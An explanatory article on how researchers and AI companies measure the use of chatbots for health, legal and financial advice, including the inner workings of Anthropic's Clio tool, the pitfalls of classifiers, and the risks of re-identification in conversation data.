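# Measuring how people use AI assistants for health, legal and financial advice while protecting their privacy

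## What counts as high-stakes advice, and who can see it being given?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots open to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. People ask them questions in ordinary language, many of them about a symptom, a debt or a dispute with a landlord. High-stakes advice is guidance on what a person should do that, if wrong, could seriously harm their health, money or legal position, or harm someone who depends on them. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers give such guidance under professional rules. When an assistant gives it, the conversation is private. The company behind the assistant stores it, and hardly anyone outside the company can study it.

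Estimates of how commonly people use AI assistants for high-stakes advice depend on what researchers count as advice, what unit they count in, and which conversations they find.

### Information and advice

Someone who asks "Should I stop my statin?" is seeking advice, because the answer recommends whether to stop taking a cholesterol-lowering drug, while someone who asks "What does high cholesterol mean?" is seeking information. Many questions fall between the two. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 health conversations by purpose and describe a spectrum from general education to personal circumstances. They give the ambiguous example of "what are the side effects of metformin", a question about a common diabetes drug that could come from a student preparing for an exam or a patient who felt sick after taking it.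 Their classifier, a model that assigns each conversation to a category from a fixed list, defaults to general education when the text doesn't make the purpose clear, so their count of personal health questions may be too low.

Factual questions about doses, notices and pensions can also be high-stakes, because the answer may decide what people do even when they haven't asked for advice. "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" has an answer printed on the packet, but that amount can be dangerous for someone who has liver disease or has already taken a cold remedy containing paracetamol. If someone facing eviction asks "How long does a tenant have to answer an eviction notice?", they will read the reply as a deadline, and they could lose their home if the number given applies only in a neighbouring state. A careless answer to "How is an early pension withdrawal taxed?" leaves a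 person with other savings facing an unwelcome tax bill, but a person who empties their only pension may have no way to put the money back.

The stakes of advice depend on the person as well as the subject. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to measure how much the person matters. They wrote health and money questions modelled on Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once using a particular user's profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote the profiles, which covered low, medium and high levels of vulnerability. Answers that scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. In one example, a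 user asks about getting in shape for a big event and the assistant suggests a moderate calorie deficit, which is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

The exact scores deserve little weight because they came from an AI judge that Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate against human experts, but the direction of the results was the same for all three models and both subjects. Their follow-up experiment matters more for measurement. They added to the questions either the details that users said they would disclose or the details that professionals thought relevant to safety, and neither addition fully closed the gap. Even a complete record of a conversation may therefore lack the fact that made the question dangerous. The person at risk may also be someone other than the user. Costa-Gomes and colleagues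 found that about one in seven Copilot conversations on symptoms or conditions concerned somebody else, such as a child or an ageing parent.

### Messages, conversations, users and people

A figure for health use can be a share of messages, conversations, users or a population. A message is a single prompt, and a conversation is a thread of prompts and replies. A user is, in practice, an account. A population is everyone in a country or age group, including people who have never used a chatbot.

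OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives figures on several of these bases. Healthcare accounts for more than 5% of ChatGPT messages, one in four weekly users sends a healthcare prompt in a given week, and three in five US adults in a company survey had used AI tools for their health in the past three months. An invented example shows how these can all be true. Suppose 100 users each send 20 messages a week, in five conversations of four messages, and 25 of them send four health messages each.

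- Health makes up 100 of 2,000 messages, or 5%.
- It involves 25 of 100 users, or 25%.
- If each of the 25 asks all four questions in one sitting, health appears in 25 of 500 conversations, or 5%.
- If each of them drops one health question into four separate conversations, health appears in 100 of 500, or 20%.

The same 100 health messages can give a health share of 5%, 20% or 25%, depending on the base, so the claim that "a tenth of chatbot use is about health" has no definite meaning unless the base is stated.

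The period belongs to the base as well. OpenAI counts more than 40 million people a day with healthcare questions, roughly 5% of its 800 million weekly users, against a quarter of those users over a full week. Stretch the window to a year and the share of people grows again. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations shared by volunteers, 10.2% of a year's conversations were mainly about health, while 49% of the people had at least one health conversation. (The second figure also admits conversations in which health was only a secondary subject, so the definition changed along with the base.)

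The number of accounts may not match the number of people, because one person may have two accounts and a family may share one. A company also can't tell from its own records what share of a country asks chatbots about health, because those records don't include people who use only a rival's assistant or none.

### Four sources of evidence

Evidence on high-stakes use comes from four kinds of source, and each has a blind spot that another partly covers.

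| Source | Who holds it | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The company that runs the assistant | Real questions at full scale, with time, device and country | What users did next; use of rival assistants |
| Public conversation datasets | Anyone who downloads them | Full text that outsiders can read and recheck | Typical use, since contributors chose an unusual service and agreed to publication |
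| Opt-in panels | The university or firm that recruits the panel | Conversations linked to facts about the person, over months | The habits of people who refuse to share |
| Surveys | Polling organisations and researchers | Shares of a population, people's reasons, what they say they did | What people typed and what the assistant replied |

Provider logs are by far the largest source, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold the data on real-world use. Outsiders can read the analyses those companies publish, which reflect real use but often address the company's questions rather than the reader's. Anthropic has begun to let a few outside groups ask their own questions through Anthropic Insights, its tool for sorting conversations into categories without showing anyone the text. Even full access to logs would not show what people did after the conversation. Costa-Gomes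 and colleagues, working inside Microsoft, could see what people asked but not whether they later saw a doctor or made a better decision.

These conversations are also not always private. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and grade the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which in some cases includes where the user may live. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too. Some services also expose conversations to advertising and analytics firms. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited the websites of 42 chatbot platforms, including specialised health and legal ones, and found that 21 passed conversation titles to outside trackers and nine passed on users' prompts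 word for word. Researchers studying harm from bad medical advice generally have no such access.

The best-known public dataset is WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free use of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in exchange for the right to publish the conversations. They put the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and demonstrations, and didn't require an account. Visitors had to accept a data agreement and then confirm, in a separate pop-up, that the researchers could publish or share their data. Between April 2023 and the start of May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. They released the text with each user's state and country and a hashed IP address, a code that stands in for the address and stays the same from one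 visit to the next.

WildChat is valuable because anyone can read a conversation and check whether a classifier labelled it correctly, but its users were unusual. Zhao and colleagues expect that most worked in or around IT, that links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and that anonymity attracted people with something to hide. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, about 62% involved creative writing and similar help. Because of these differences, some research questions that worked well when Anthropic's outside partners first tested them on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. A later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but daily traffic in the later months has huge unexplained jumps. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, therefore keeps only the conversations from before September 2024. It also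 treats results about individual users with caution, because only a hashed IP address links one visit to the next.

Opt-in panels solve part of this problem. Rutgers University recruited 73,852 people in the United States who shared a year of ChatGPT conversations. Its figures are based on the 65,689 adults among them and their 3.4 million conversations. The researchers have some information about each panelist, so they can compare mothers with fathers or older people with younger ones, which WildChat does not allow. It is hard to say whether people with an embarrassing illness or a pending court case, who are of most interest here, join such a panel as readily as everyone else.

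Only surveys reach people who never use a chatbot. In *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the US health policy organisation KFF, 32% of adults said they had used a chatbot this way in the past year. Surveys can also ask about motives and outcomes. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) gives people's reasons, such as making their own diagnosis or understanding lab results, and reports that nearly all of these users found the information helpful. However, users can find an answer helpful even if it is wrong. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) asked about reliance, the degree to which people act on what an assistant tells them. Of 63 chatbot users, 30 said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it. This shows that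 researchers can ask about reliance, but a sample this small, recruited from an online platform for paid survey work, is weak evidence about the general public.

### Why deleting names is not enough

Researchers who publish findings from private conversations start with two basic protections meant to prevent re-identification, the linking of supposedly anonymous data to a particular person. The first is removing personal identifiers, which are details that point to a person, such as a name, address or account number. Software usually does this. OpenAI, for example, has released a small model called Privacy Filter that finds and masks such details in free text, and the company runs ChatGPT conversations through a version of it before contractors read them. OpenAI warns that the model can miss unusual identifiers. The second protection is aggregation, which means publishing totals instead of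 individual records.

In an invented case, a woman tells an assistant that she drives the school bus in a town of 3,000 people, that she had her second kidney transplant in March, and that her husband's bakery has just closed. She then asks about her drinking. The text contains no name, address or number for software to mask, but any neighbour who read it would recognise her and learn about her drinking.

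In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how well removing identifiers protects such stories. They ran Microsoft's commercial identifier-removal tool over patient profiles from medical licensing exam questions. They then simulated an attacker who knew three facts from one patient's profile, worded differently from the original. A search program found the cleaned records that most closely matched each fact and chose the record with the most matches. It picked the right one 79% of the time, compared with 92% for uncleaned records. A language model then compared the matched record with the original, claim by claim. By this measure, 74% of the information remained, compared with 85% for uncleaned records, so the tool added very little protection. On WildChat conversations, the attack found the right record 82% of the time after cleaning.

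The attacker in the test starts with true facts about someone whose record is in the data. A relative, an employer or a former spouse is more likely to know this much than a stranger is, so these percentages do not mean that a stranger could name four patients in five. But AI agents are making identification easier for strangers. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents redacted conversations between people and chatbots, and the agents traced some of them to specific individuals by checking small clues against public sources. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar attempt on interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had released without names. The agent proposed identities for 11 of the scientists, at least two of them doubtful. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 claim that tracing a WildChat conversation back to its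 author was not feasible now looks too strong.

Aggregation protects privacy better, because totals contain no individual stories for a reader to recognise. This protection weakens as the groups get smaller. In one sample month, OpenAI counted 54,660 healthcare messages from places in Oregon more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital, but only 32 from such places in Connecticut, which could have come from a handful of people. Publishers therefore often withhold figures for small groups, and some add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what they publish.

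All of these protections work by discarding detail, which an analyst needs to assess high-stakes conversations. The bus driver's transplant makes her recognisable, but it also determines whether an ordinary painkiller such as ibuprofen is safe for her. An analyst who never learns of the transplant will group her question with everyone else's questions about painkillers. Kempermann and colleagues' judge could not tell a safe answer from an unsafe one without the user's circumstances, and Xin and colleagues' attacker used those circumstances to find the record. A request for a pasta recipe raises neither the safety problem nor the privacy problem. The conversations that matter most for safety are also the most sensitive, often because of the same few words.

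## How can a company study conversations that nobody reads?

Anthropic has an AI model read the conversations, and its researchers see only counts and short descriptions of large groups of them. The tool is called Anthropic Insights, and was known as Clio until 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and publishes its main prompts, the written instructions that the models follow. Anthropic built the tool partly because no team of people could read millions of messages a day, and partly to find uses that nobody had thought to look for. A researcher counting from a fixed list of categories would miss those uses, so the tool forms its categories from the conversations.

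Anthropic's published research uses a version of Clio that gives employees no access to the raw text of conversations. However, a small number of employees can open conversations for purposes such as enforcing the company's rules. Anthropic also runs a safety version of Clio, and according to *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff can link its results back to individual accounts.

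### From one conversation to a count

Suppose Maria Kowalski, who lives in the small town of Ashby, writes to Claude about her 81-year-old father. He takes Coumadin, a brand of the blood thinner warfarin, and a dentist at the Ashby clinic has just put him on metronidazole, an antibiotic. He has taken two doses, and his gums bled this morning. She asks whether he should skip tonight's Coumadin. Claude explains that the antibiotic can strengthen the blood thinner's effect and tells her to phone his doctor straight away. She then asks for help with an email to her manager about taking the afternoon off.

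A conversation enters a study only if a random sample picks it. To study general use, Tamkin and colleagues drew a million conversations at random from just over a week of October 2024, so short and long conversations had the same chance of being picked. To compare languages, they drew Claude's replies at random and kept the conversation containing each one. That method favours long conversations, which contain more replies, so an hour of questions about a diagnosis is more likely to appear than a single question about a dose. Both samples left out business customers. An analyst can also narrow a sample with a screener, a yes-or-no question that a model answers about each conversation, such as whether it concerns US politics.

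A model then answers a list of questions, called facets, about every remaining conversation, though ordinary software can handle some of them, such as counting the turns. For others, the model gives a label or a score, such as the language or a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning the conversation is. The facet that reveals most about subjects is an open-ended question about the user's overall request. In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered it in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including the names of people and places. For Maria's conversation, it might write that the user wants advice on whether an elderly parent should skip a blood thinner after starting an antibiotic.

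The summary leaves out her name, the town and the clinic. It also leaves out "Coumadin", because a brand name is a proper noun. The bleeding gums may be missing too, although they are the most urgent fact, because the facet covers only the request. The email to her manager is also missing, which is an example of the main error Tamkin and colleagues found when they compared summaries with conversations. In long conversations on several subjects, the model sometimes left out some of the requests. The model also doesn't always follow its instructions. In the paper's worked examples from WildChat, the summaries still name Minecraft and England, and a request about video marketing has become one about digital marketing.

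From here on, the software uses only the summaries. It turns each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that act as coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions. Maria's summary is close to one about drinking alcohol while taking antidepressants, though the two share few words, and far from one about a pasta recipe.

An algorithm called k-means then divides the map into k groups, or clusters, where k is a number that the analyst chooses. It works as follows:

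1. Place k provisional centres on the map.
2. Assign every summary to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its summaries.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no summary changes group.

This can be done by hand if each summary has two numbers instead of 768. Suppose Maria's summary is at (9, 2), the antidepressant question at (8, 3), a pasta recipe at (2, 9) and a bread recipe at (1, 8). One centre starts on Maria's summary and the other on the pasta recipe. The antidepressant question joins Maria's group and the bread recipe joins the pasta group. The centres move to (8.5, 2.5) and (1.5, 8.5), no summary changes group, and the algorithm stops. These steps reduce the total squared distance between the summaries and their centres, which ends at 2, or 0.5 per summary.

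K-means assigns every summary to a cluster, even if it fits none of them well. The number of clusters, k, determines how specific they are. With a small k, Maria's question would be grouped with all the others about medicines, while a large k might put questions about blood thinners in their own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

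The tool then applies a minimum cluster size. It withholds any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one person who asks the same question 200 times cannot produce a published cluster. Suppose Maria's cluster holds 400 conversations from 370 accounts and the minimum is 50 of each. Her cluster meets both minimums. If a larger k had split off the 12 conversations about blood thinners and antibiotics, those 12 would have been too few. Anthropic now merges some undersized clusters, so a published cluster can combine quite different activities.

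A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, then writes a name and a two-sentence description for each cluster, using 50 summaries drawn at random from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. The wording is meant to fit the cluster but not its neighbours. Maria's summary has a one-in-eight chance of being drawn. Her cluster might be named "Answer questions about combining prescription medicines".

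Before an analyst sees that name, a model rates it and the description for privacy from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify a person, a 2 that it could identify a particular organisation or community, and a 3 that it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. A 5 means it contains no identifying detail. The tool drops clusters that score below 3. The scale measures how easily a reader could identify someone, regardless of how sensitive the subject is. In the prompt's examples, a discussion of severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 and a request about the website of a named bubble-tea shop scores 2. Maria's cluster would score 5, but it would score 2 if its description mentioned patients of the Ashby clinic.

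Because a large sample yields thousands of clusters, the model finally arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes batches of about 40 similar clusters, proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. The number of clusters shrinks by the same ratio at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has 100 in the middle. Maria's cluster might sit under "Give guidance on medicines and treatments", which might sit under "Advise on personal health". The top level can be almost too broad to use. In one of the paper's examples, a technical question about training a language model ends up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

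The analyst sees the cluster's name, description and size, and how its conversations break down by other facets, such as language or number of turns. Maria's conversation appears only as one of the 400 counted in the cluster. Unless another facet recorded it, the analyst cannot tell how many of the 400 involved someone who was already bleeding, or how many of Claude's answers were right.

### What the 2024 tests measured

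Tamkin and colleagues checked the stages separately by reading real conversations and summaries, which a few authorised staff are allowed to do. They then tested most of the process at once on synthetic conversations whose subjects they already knew.

| What they checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries match the conversations | 200 conversations, half of them flagged by safety software | 96% accurate |
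| Cluster names fit the contents | 183 clusters | 99% accurate for ordinary conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
| Conversations belong in their clusters | 5,904 assignments | About 3% misplaced |
| The tool recovers known subjects | 19,476 ordinary synthetic conversations | 94% accurate |
| The tool recovers known harmful subjects | 19,488 synthetic conversations | 84% accurate |

For the ordinary synthetic set, the researchers chose 20 broad subjects, such as financial planning and investment. Claude generated narrower topics within each and wrote conversations about them in 15 languages. The tool summarised and clustered these conversations without the subject labels. A model then matched each cluster to one of the 20 subjects, and the researchers counted how many conversations were under the right one. Random guessing would have been right 5% of the time. Accuracy varied little by language,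 from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower score on harmful subjects partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the synthetic conversations worse.

The test was easier than real use because Claude wrote each synthetic conversation around one topic, while Maria's moved from warfarin to an email. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which accompanied the first outside studies, estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. Each of these conversations still goes into only one cluster.

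The subjects in the test were also about equally common, and rare subjects are much harder to count. If 1% of conversations concern doses and the tool wrongly files 1% of the others with them, the count roughly doubles. Some published shares are far smaller. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), based on 250,000 conversations from one week, puts requests for advice on whom or what to vote for at about 0.01% of US conversations. That is 25 conversations at most, so a few dozen wrong labels could greatly change the figure.

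The biggest limit on the 2024 figures is that they cover only facets about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns against citing them for facets that judge Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which the original paper did not validate. The paper did compare the 1-to-5 rating of concern with human ratings of the same 200 conversations, and found a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means an identical ordering. The tests therefore provide good evidence that the tool can recognise a conversation about medicines, but little evidence about whether it can recognise dangerous advice.

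Tamkin and colleagues used an automated rater to score the privacy of a sample of 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the summary stage, about 1.5% did. Almost all of the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower. These results depend on the rater's accuracy. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had made the unsafe examples by inserting invented private details into safe descriptions. A name or an address is easier to spot than a combination of facts like the bus driver's. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, also found the automated check unreliable when they attacked a local copy of the tool.

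Anthropic has changed the tool since 2024. It did not support analysis by place then, but *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by one of the outside teams, used results for 153 countries. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a newer system that samples conversations every day, so researchers can follow use by day and hour. For the outside studies, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before releasing it. The company also plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change the description prompts so that the results repeat less distinctive wording. The models are newer too, and Shao and colleagues developed their facets with Claude Haiku 4.5. Current models probably summarise better than those of 2024, but researchers still have to frame their questions well.

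### How a facet can mislead

If a facet requires a judgment about every conversation, the model produces one even when the conversation contains no basis for it. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical facet about users' attitudes to running. The model labels someone who asks for book recommendations "dislikes running", inferring that people who read prefer to sit still. This kind of error is harder to notice when the facet asks what the assistant did wrong. Claude gave Maria sensible advice, but a model that has to name a fault might write that Claude failed to ask about her father's other medicines. Thousands of such answers would form a cluster called something like "Gave medication advice without a full history". The cluster would look like evidence of widespread harm, even though the facet had required the model to name a fault in every conversation.

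Descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. Anthropic wants to notice misuse, so the prompts include the instruction that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". This favours recall, the share of real problems that the tool finds, over precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. Claude's tendency to name a problem when asked about harms adds to the effect. According to Anthropic, legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A cluster's name also tends to reflect its most worrying members, so the typical conversation is milder than the name suggests. These tendencies particularly distort the study of high-stakes advice, because an assistant has no licence to practise law or medicine and "uncredentialed"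 is therefore true of every answer it gives on those subjects, good or bad.

Small changes in a facet's wording can also alter the results. Anthropic withheld one facet from a University of Oxford team because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Experiments with other labelling tasks suggest how large such effects can be. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and used each to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a number, a person or a place. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%. In the best prompt, Liu told the model to examine the meaning of the question and identify the expected type of answer. In the worst, Liu asked what kind of answer someone would expect if they asked the question. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*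 (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made little difference.

These ranges show that two researchers can mean the same thing, phrase it differently and report different numbers, as also happens with survey questionnaires. The ranges are not estimates of the error in Anthropic's tool, because neither experiment used it and GPT-4o mini is an old, small model.

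Open-ended clustering also produces different clusters each time it is run on the same conversations. If the model describes similar requests in different words, k-means may put them in different clusters. A cluster of 400 conversations about combining medicines might shrink to 250 in the next run, with the rest moved to a cluster about side effects, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

### Why nobody notices the error

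A researcher who doubts a label would normally read a hundred of the conversations behind it, but the privacy rules of Anthropic Insights prevent this. Suppose the tool reports 400 conversations under "Provide unsupervised dosing advice". Claude may have told 400 people to change their doses, or it may have told them to phone a pharmacist and been labeled too harshly. The tool's output would be the same in both cases. A privacy check would not catch the wrong label, because a false description may reveal nothing about anyone.

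When Anthropic does this kind of study internally, it rewords its questions many times over several weeks. Its outside partners couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, because its conversations are public.

For each facet, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The two agreed 56% of the time, so the researchers used the disagreements to sharpen the definitions until agreement reached 100%. The low initial agreement shows that the check was worth doing, but the final score is weak evidence of accuracy because it comes from the same conversations they used to revise the definitions. Even ten correct labels on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true error rate of about 26%, since a model with that error rate would still label all ten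 correctly about one time in twenty.

They next ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied. On some scales from 1 to 5 the model kept choosing 3, so they changed the scales to 1 to 6, which have no middle value. For facets with fixed categories, they calculated normalised entropy, which is 0 when every conversation gets the same label and 1 when the labels are spread evenly. The facet for how much was at stake in a task scored 0.75. This shows that the labels varied, but it doesn't show that they were correct, because labels assigned at random would score close to 1. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check their labels against the Claude conversations, and they expect a small number to be wrong.

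Anthropic found that a facet that passes on WildChat can still fail on Claude, whose users ask for different things. Suppose researchers want to count conversations in which someone may come to physical harm. On WildChat, the model keeps flagging poisonings in detective stories, so the researchers add an instruction to ignore hypothetical people. The model's agreement with their own labels rises to 100%. On Claude, the same instruction makes the model exclude a conversation in which a man asks what would happen "if someone" took a double dose of his heart medicine. The researchers never see his message, and their count comes out too low.

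### Safer questions, and separate counts

The simplest way to avoid forcing an answer is to let the model give none. Anthropic recommends an explicit option such as "nothing notable" or "not applicable" wherever a facet would otherwise require a judgment about every conversation. This option needs to be defined as carefully as the rest. Shao and colleagues included "not applicable" in their facet on what is at stake, giving examples such as casual chat and questions that lead to no document or other product. Maria's question about the blood thinner leads to no document, so a model that followed the examples literally would label it "not applicable" and count only her email.

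Anthropic also suggests a second safeguard, which is to filter conversations before clustering them. A separate classifier picks out the conversations that contain, for example, advice about medicines, and the tool clusters only those. The model then doesn't have to look for medication problems in unrelated conversations. But the classifier also makes mistakes, and any relevant conversations it misses are left out of the clusters.

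Researchers can also test how much the wording matters by asking the same question in several ways. Liu found that taking the majority answer from ten prompts cut the variation by about 90% and raised average accuracy by about 9%, at ten times the cost. That would be affordable for Anthropic's tool. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that extracting facets from 100,000 conversations cost $45 at 2024 prices, so ten wordings would have cost $450. Shao and colleagues' results happen to include a small check of this kind. Their rating of stakes put about 8% of all conversations in the top tier, and a separate yes-or-no question about high stakes selected 7.8%. The agreement suggests that the wording made little difference, but both questions use the same definition of stakes, so if it overlooks people like Maria, both counts will miss them.

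To measure prevalence, the share of conversations that have some feature, Anthropic advises researchers to count with a classifier that has fixed categories rather than rely on the sizes of open-ended clusters. It recommends then using clusters to see what each category contains. A fixed category such as "asks whether to change a dose" keeps the same definition across samples, and researchers can test it in advance on conversations that people have read and labelled.

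## How do ChatGPT and Copilot count health questions?

OpenAI and Microsoft count health questions with classifiers, which sort messages or conversations into categories that the companies' researchers wrote in advance. The health share is the number of messages or conversations labelled "health" divided by the size of the sample. Anthropic Insights instead groups the conversations first and names the groups afterwards.

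A fixed list of categories keeps the same definitions from one sample to the next, so other researchers can apply a published list to different conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies OpenAI's prompts to Australian messages from WildChat, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies Microsoft's health categories to conversations that ChatGPT users donated. But a question on an unlisted subject, such as eviction, falls under a broader category, so the totals don't show that anyone asked about it.

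Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, tried both methods on the same material, 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI's list gave a picture close to its worldwide one, dominated by practical guidance, information and writing. Clustering each country separately brought out religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and showed health as the largest cluster in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). But India now had 50 clusters and Brazil 36, with different boundaries. To compare the countries, the researchers merged the clusters into ten themes by matching keywords in their names. The health share rose to 10.1% in India and 17.3% in Brazil, although the conversations were the same. (All these people did paid online micro-work, so the figures don't describe their countries.)

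### The 2025 study of ChatGPT

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella borrowed their list and their title from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. The researchers set out to describe what people do with the chatbot without anyone reading their messages. They drew messages at random from the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025, which leaves out business accounts. Reports of the sample's size differ because messages and conversations have again been mixed up. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations.

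Software first strips personal identifiers from the text. A model then receives the message, up to ten of the messages before it, and a prompt that defines the categories. The earlier messages matter because "And if he's already taken it?" is a health question only to someone who knows what "it" is. Five classifiers label the messages by:

- whether the message is part of paid work
- whether the user is asking for something, wants a task done, or is expressing a view or feeling
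- which of 24 topics it belongs to
- which work activity it resembles, from a list of 333 based on O\*NET, a US database of occupations
- whether the user seems satisfied with the answer, judging by what they write next.

The researchers checked the classifiers against human labels on WildChat conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical commentary, points out that the check used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other. The small sample is a particular problem for health, because if about 6% of the conversations concerned health, the sample included only eight or nine of them, and probably fewer given how much of WildChat is creative writing. A classifier could miss a third of all health questions and still do well on such a small test.

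Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the model's labels on 194 donated conversations, which one of them also labelled by hand. For the asking, doing and expressing labels, agreement corrected for chance was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. Agreement was weakest for "expressing": the human reader gave the same label to only 35% of the conversations the model had put in that category. Many of the others combined a disclosure with a request, as when a user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A single label fits poorly when a worried person has a practical question. Because the check used a different sample and slightly altered versions of OpenAI's definitions, its scores don't show how accurate OpenAI's original labelling was. The check also didn't cover the 24 topics, which a health count depends on.

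Chatterji and colleagues also linked messages to users' jobs and education without seeing any individual's messages, job or education. They used a secure data room, which lets researchers query sensitive records but not look at them. According to Harvard D3, a research institute, an outside vendor held the employment data and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries. The room released results only for groups of at least 100 users, so a query about the messages of 80 pharmacists would return no result. The researchers found that work use is more common among educated people in highly paid professions. The same method could in principle show which groups ask about health, but they used it mainly to study work.

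### Where health, law and money go

OpenAI groups its 24 topics into seven broad ones: practical guidance, seeking information, writing, technical help, multimedia, self-expression and other. One of the 24 is "health, fitness, beauty or self-care", which made up 5.7% of messages. It is part of practical guidance, along with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas. The 24-topic version therefore counts questions about chest pain and face cream together, and the seven-topic version also counts them with homework help.

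ChatGPT's list has no topic for law or personal finance. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives Microsoft's 30 topics for Copilot, which include "Money" but nothing for law. Four invented messages show where such questions would probably go under the two lists.

| Message | ChatGPT topic | Copilot topic |
|---|---|---|
| "Should my father skip tonight's blood thinner?" | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | Health and Fitness |
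| "Make this appeal to my health insurer firmer" | Editing, under writing | Health and Fitness, or Money |
| "How long do I have to answer an eviction notice?" | Specific information, or how-to advice | No obvious place |
| "Should I cash in my pension to clear a debt?" | How-to advice | Money |

A count of high-stakes use on ChatGPT would reliably include only the first message. It would miss even some health questions, because a factual question about a symptom can look like a request for specific information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say the broad "seeking information" category covers symptoms, legal clarifications and celebrity trivia.

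Like the topic labels, OpenAI's asking, doing and expressing labels don't separate requests for information from requests for advice. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* reproduces OpenAI's prompt, which defines asking as "seeking information or advice" that helps someone be better informed or make better decisions. "What does high cholesterol mean?" and "Should I stop my statin?" therefore get the same label. About 52% of ChatGPT messages were asking, but that figure doesn't show how many people wanted to know what they should do. Microsoft's scheme separates "searching for information" from "getting feedback or advice", but the second category also includes brainstorming and emotional support.

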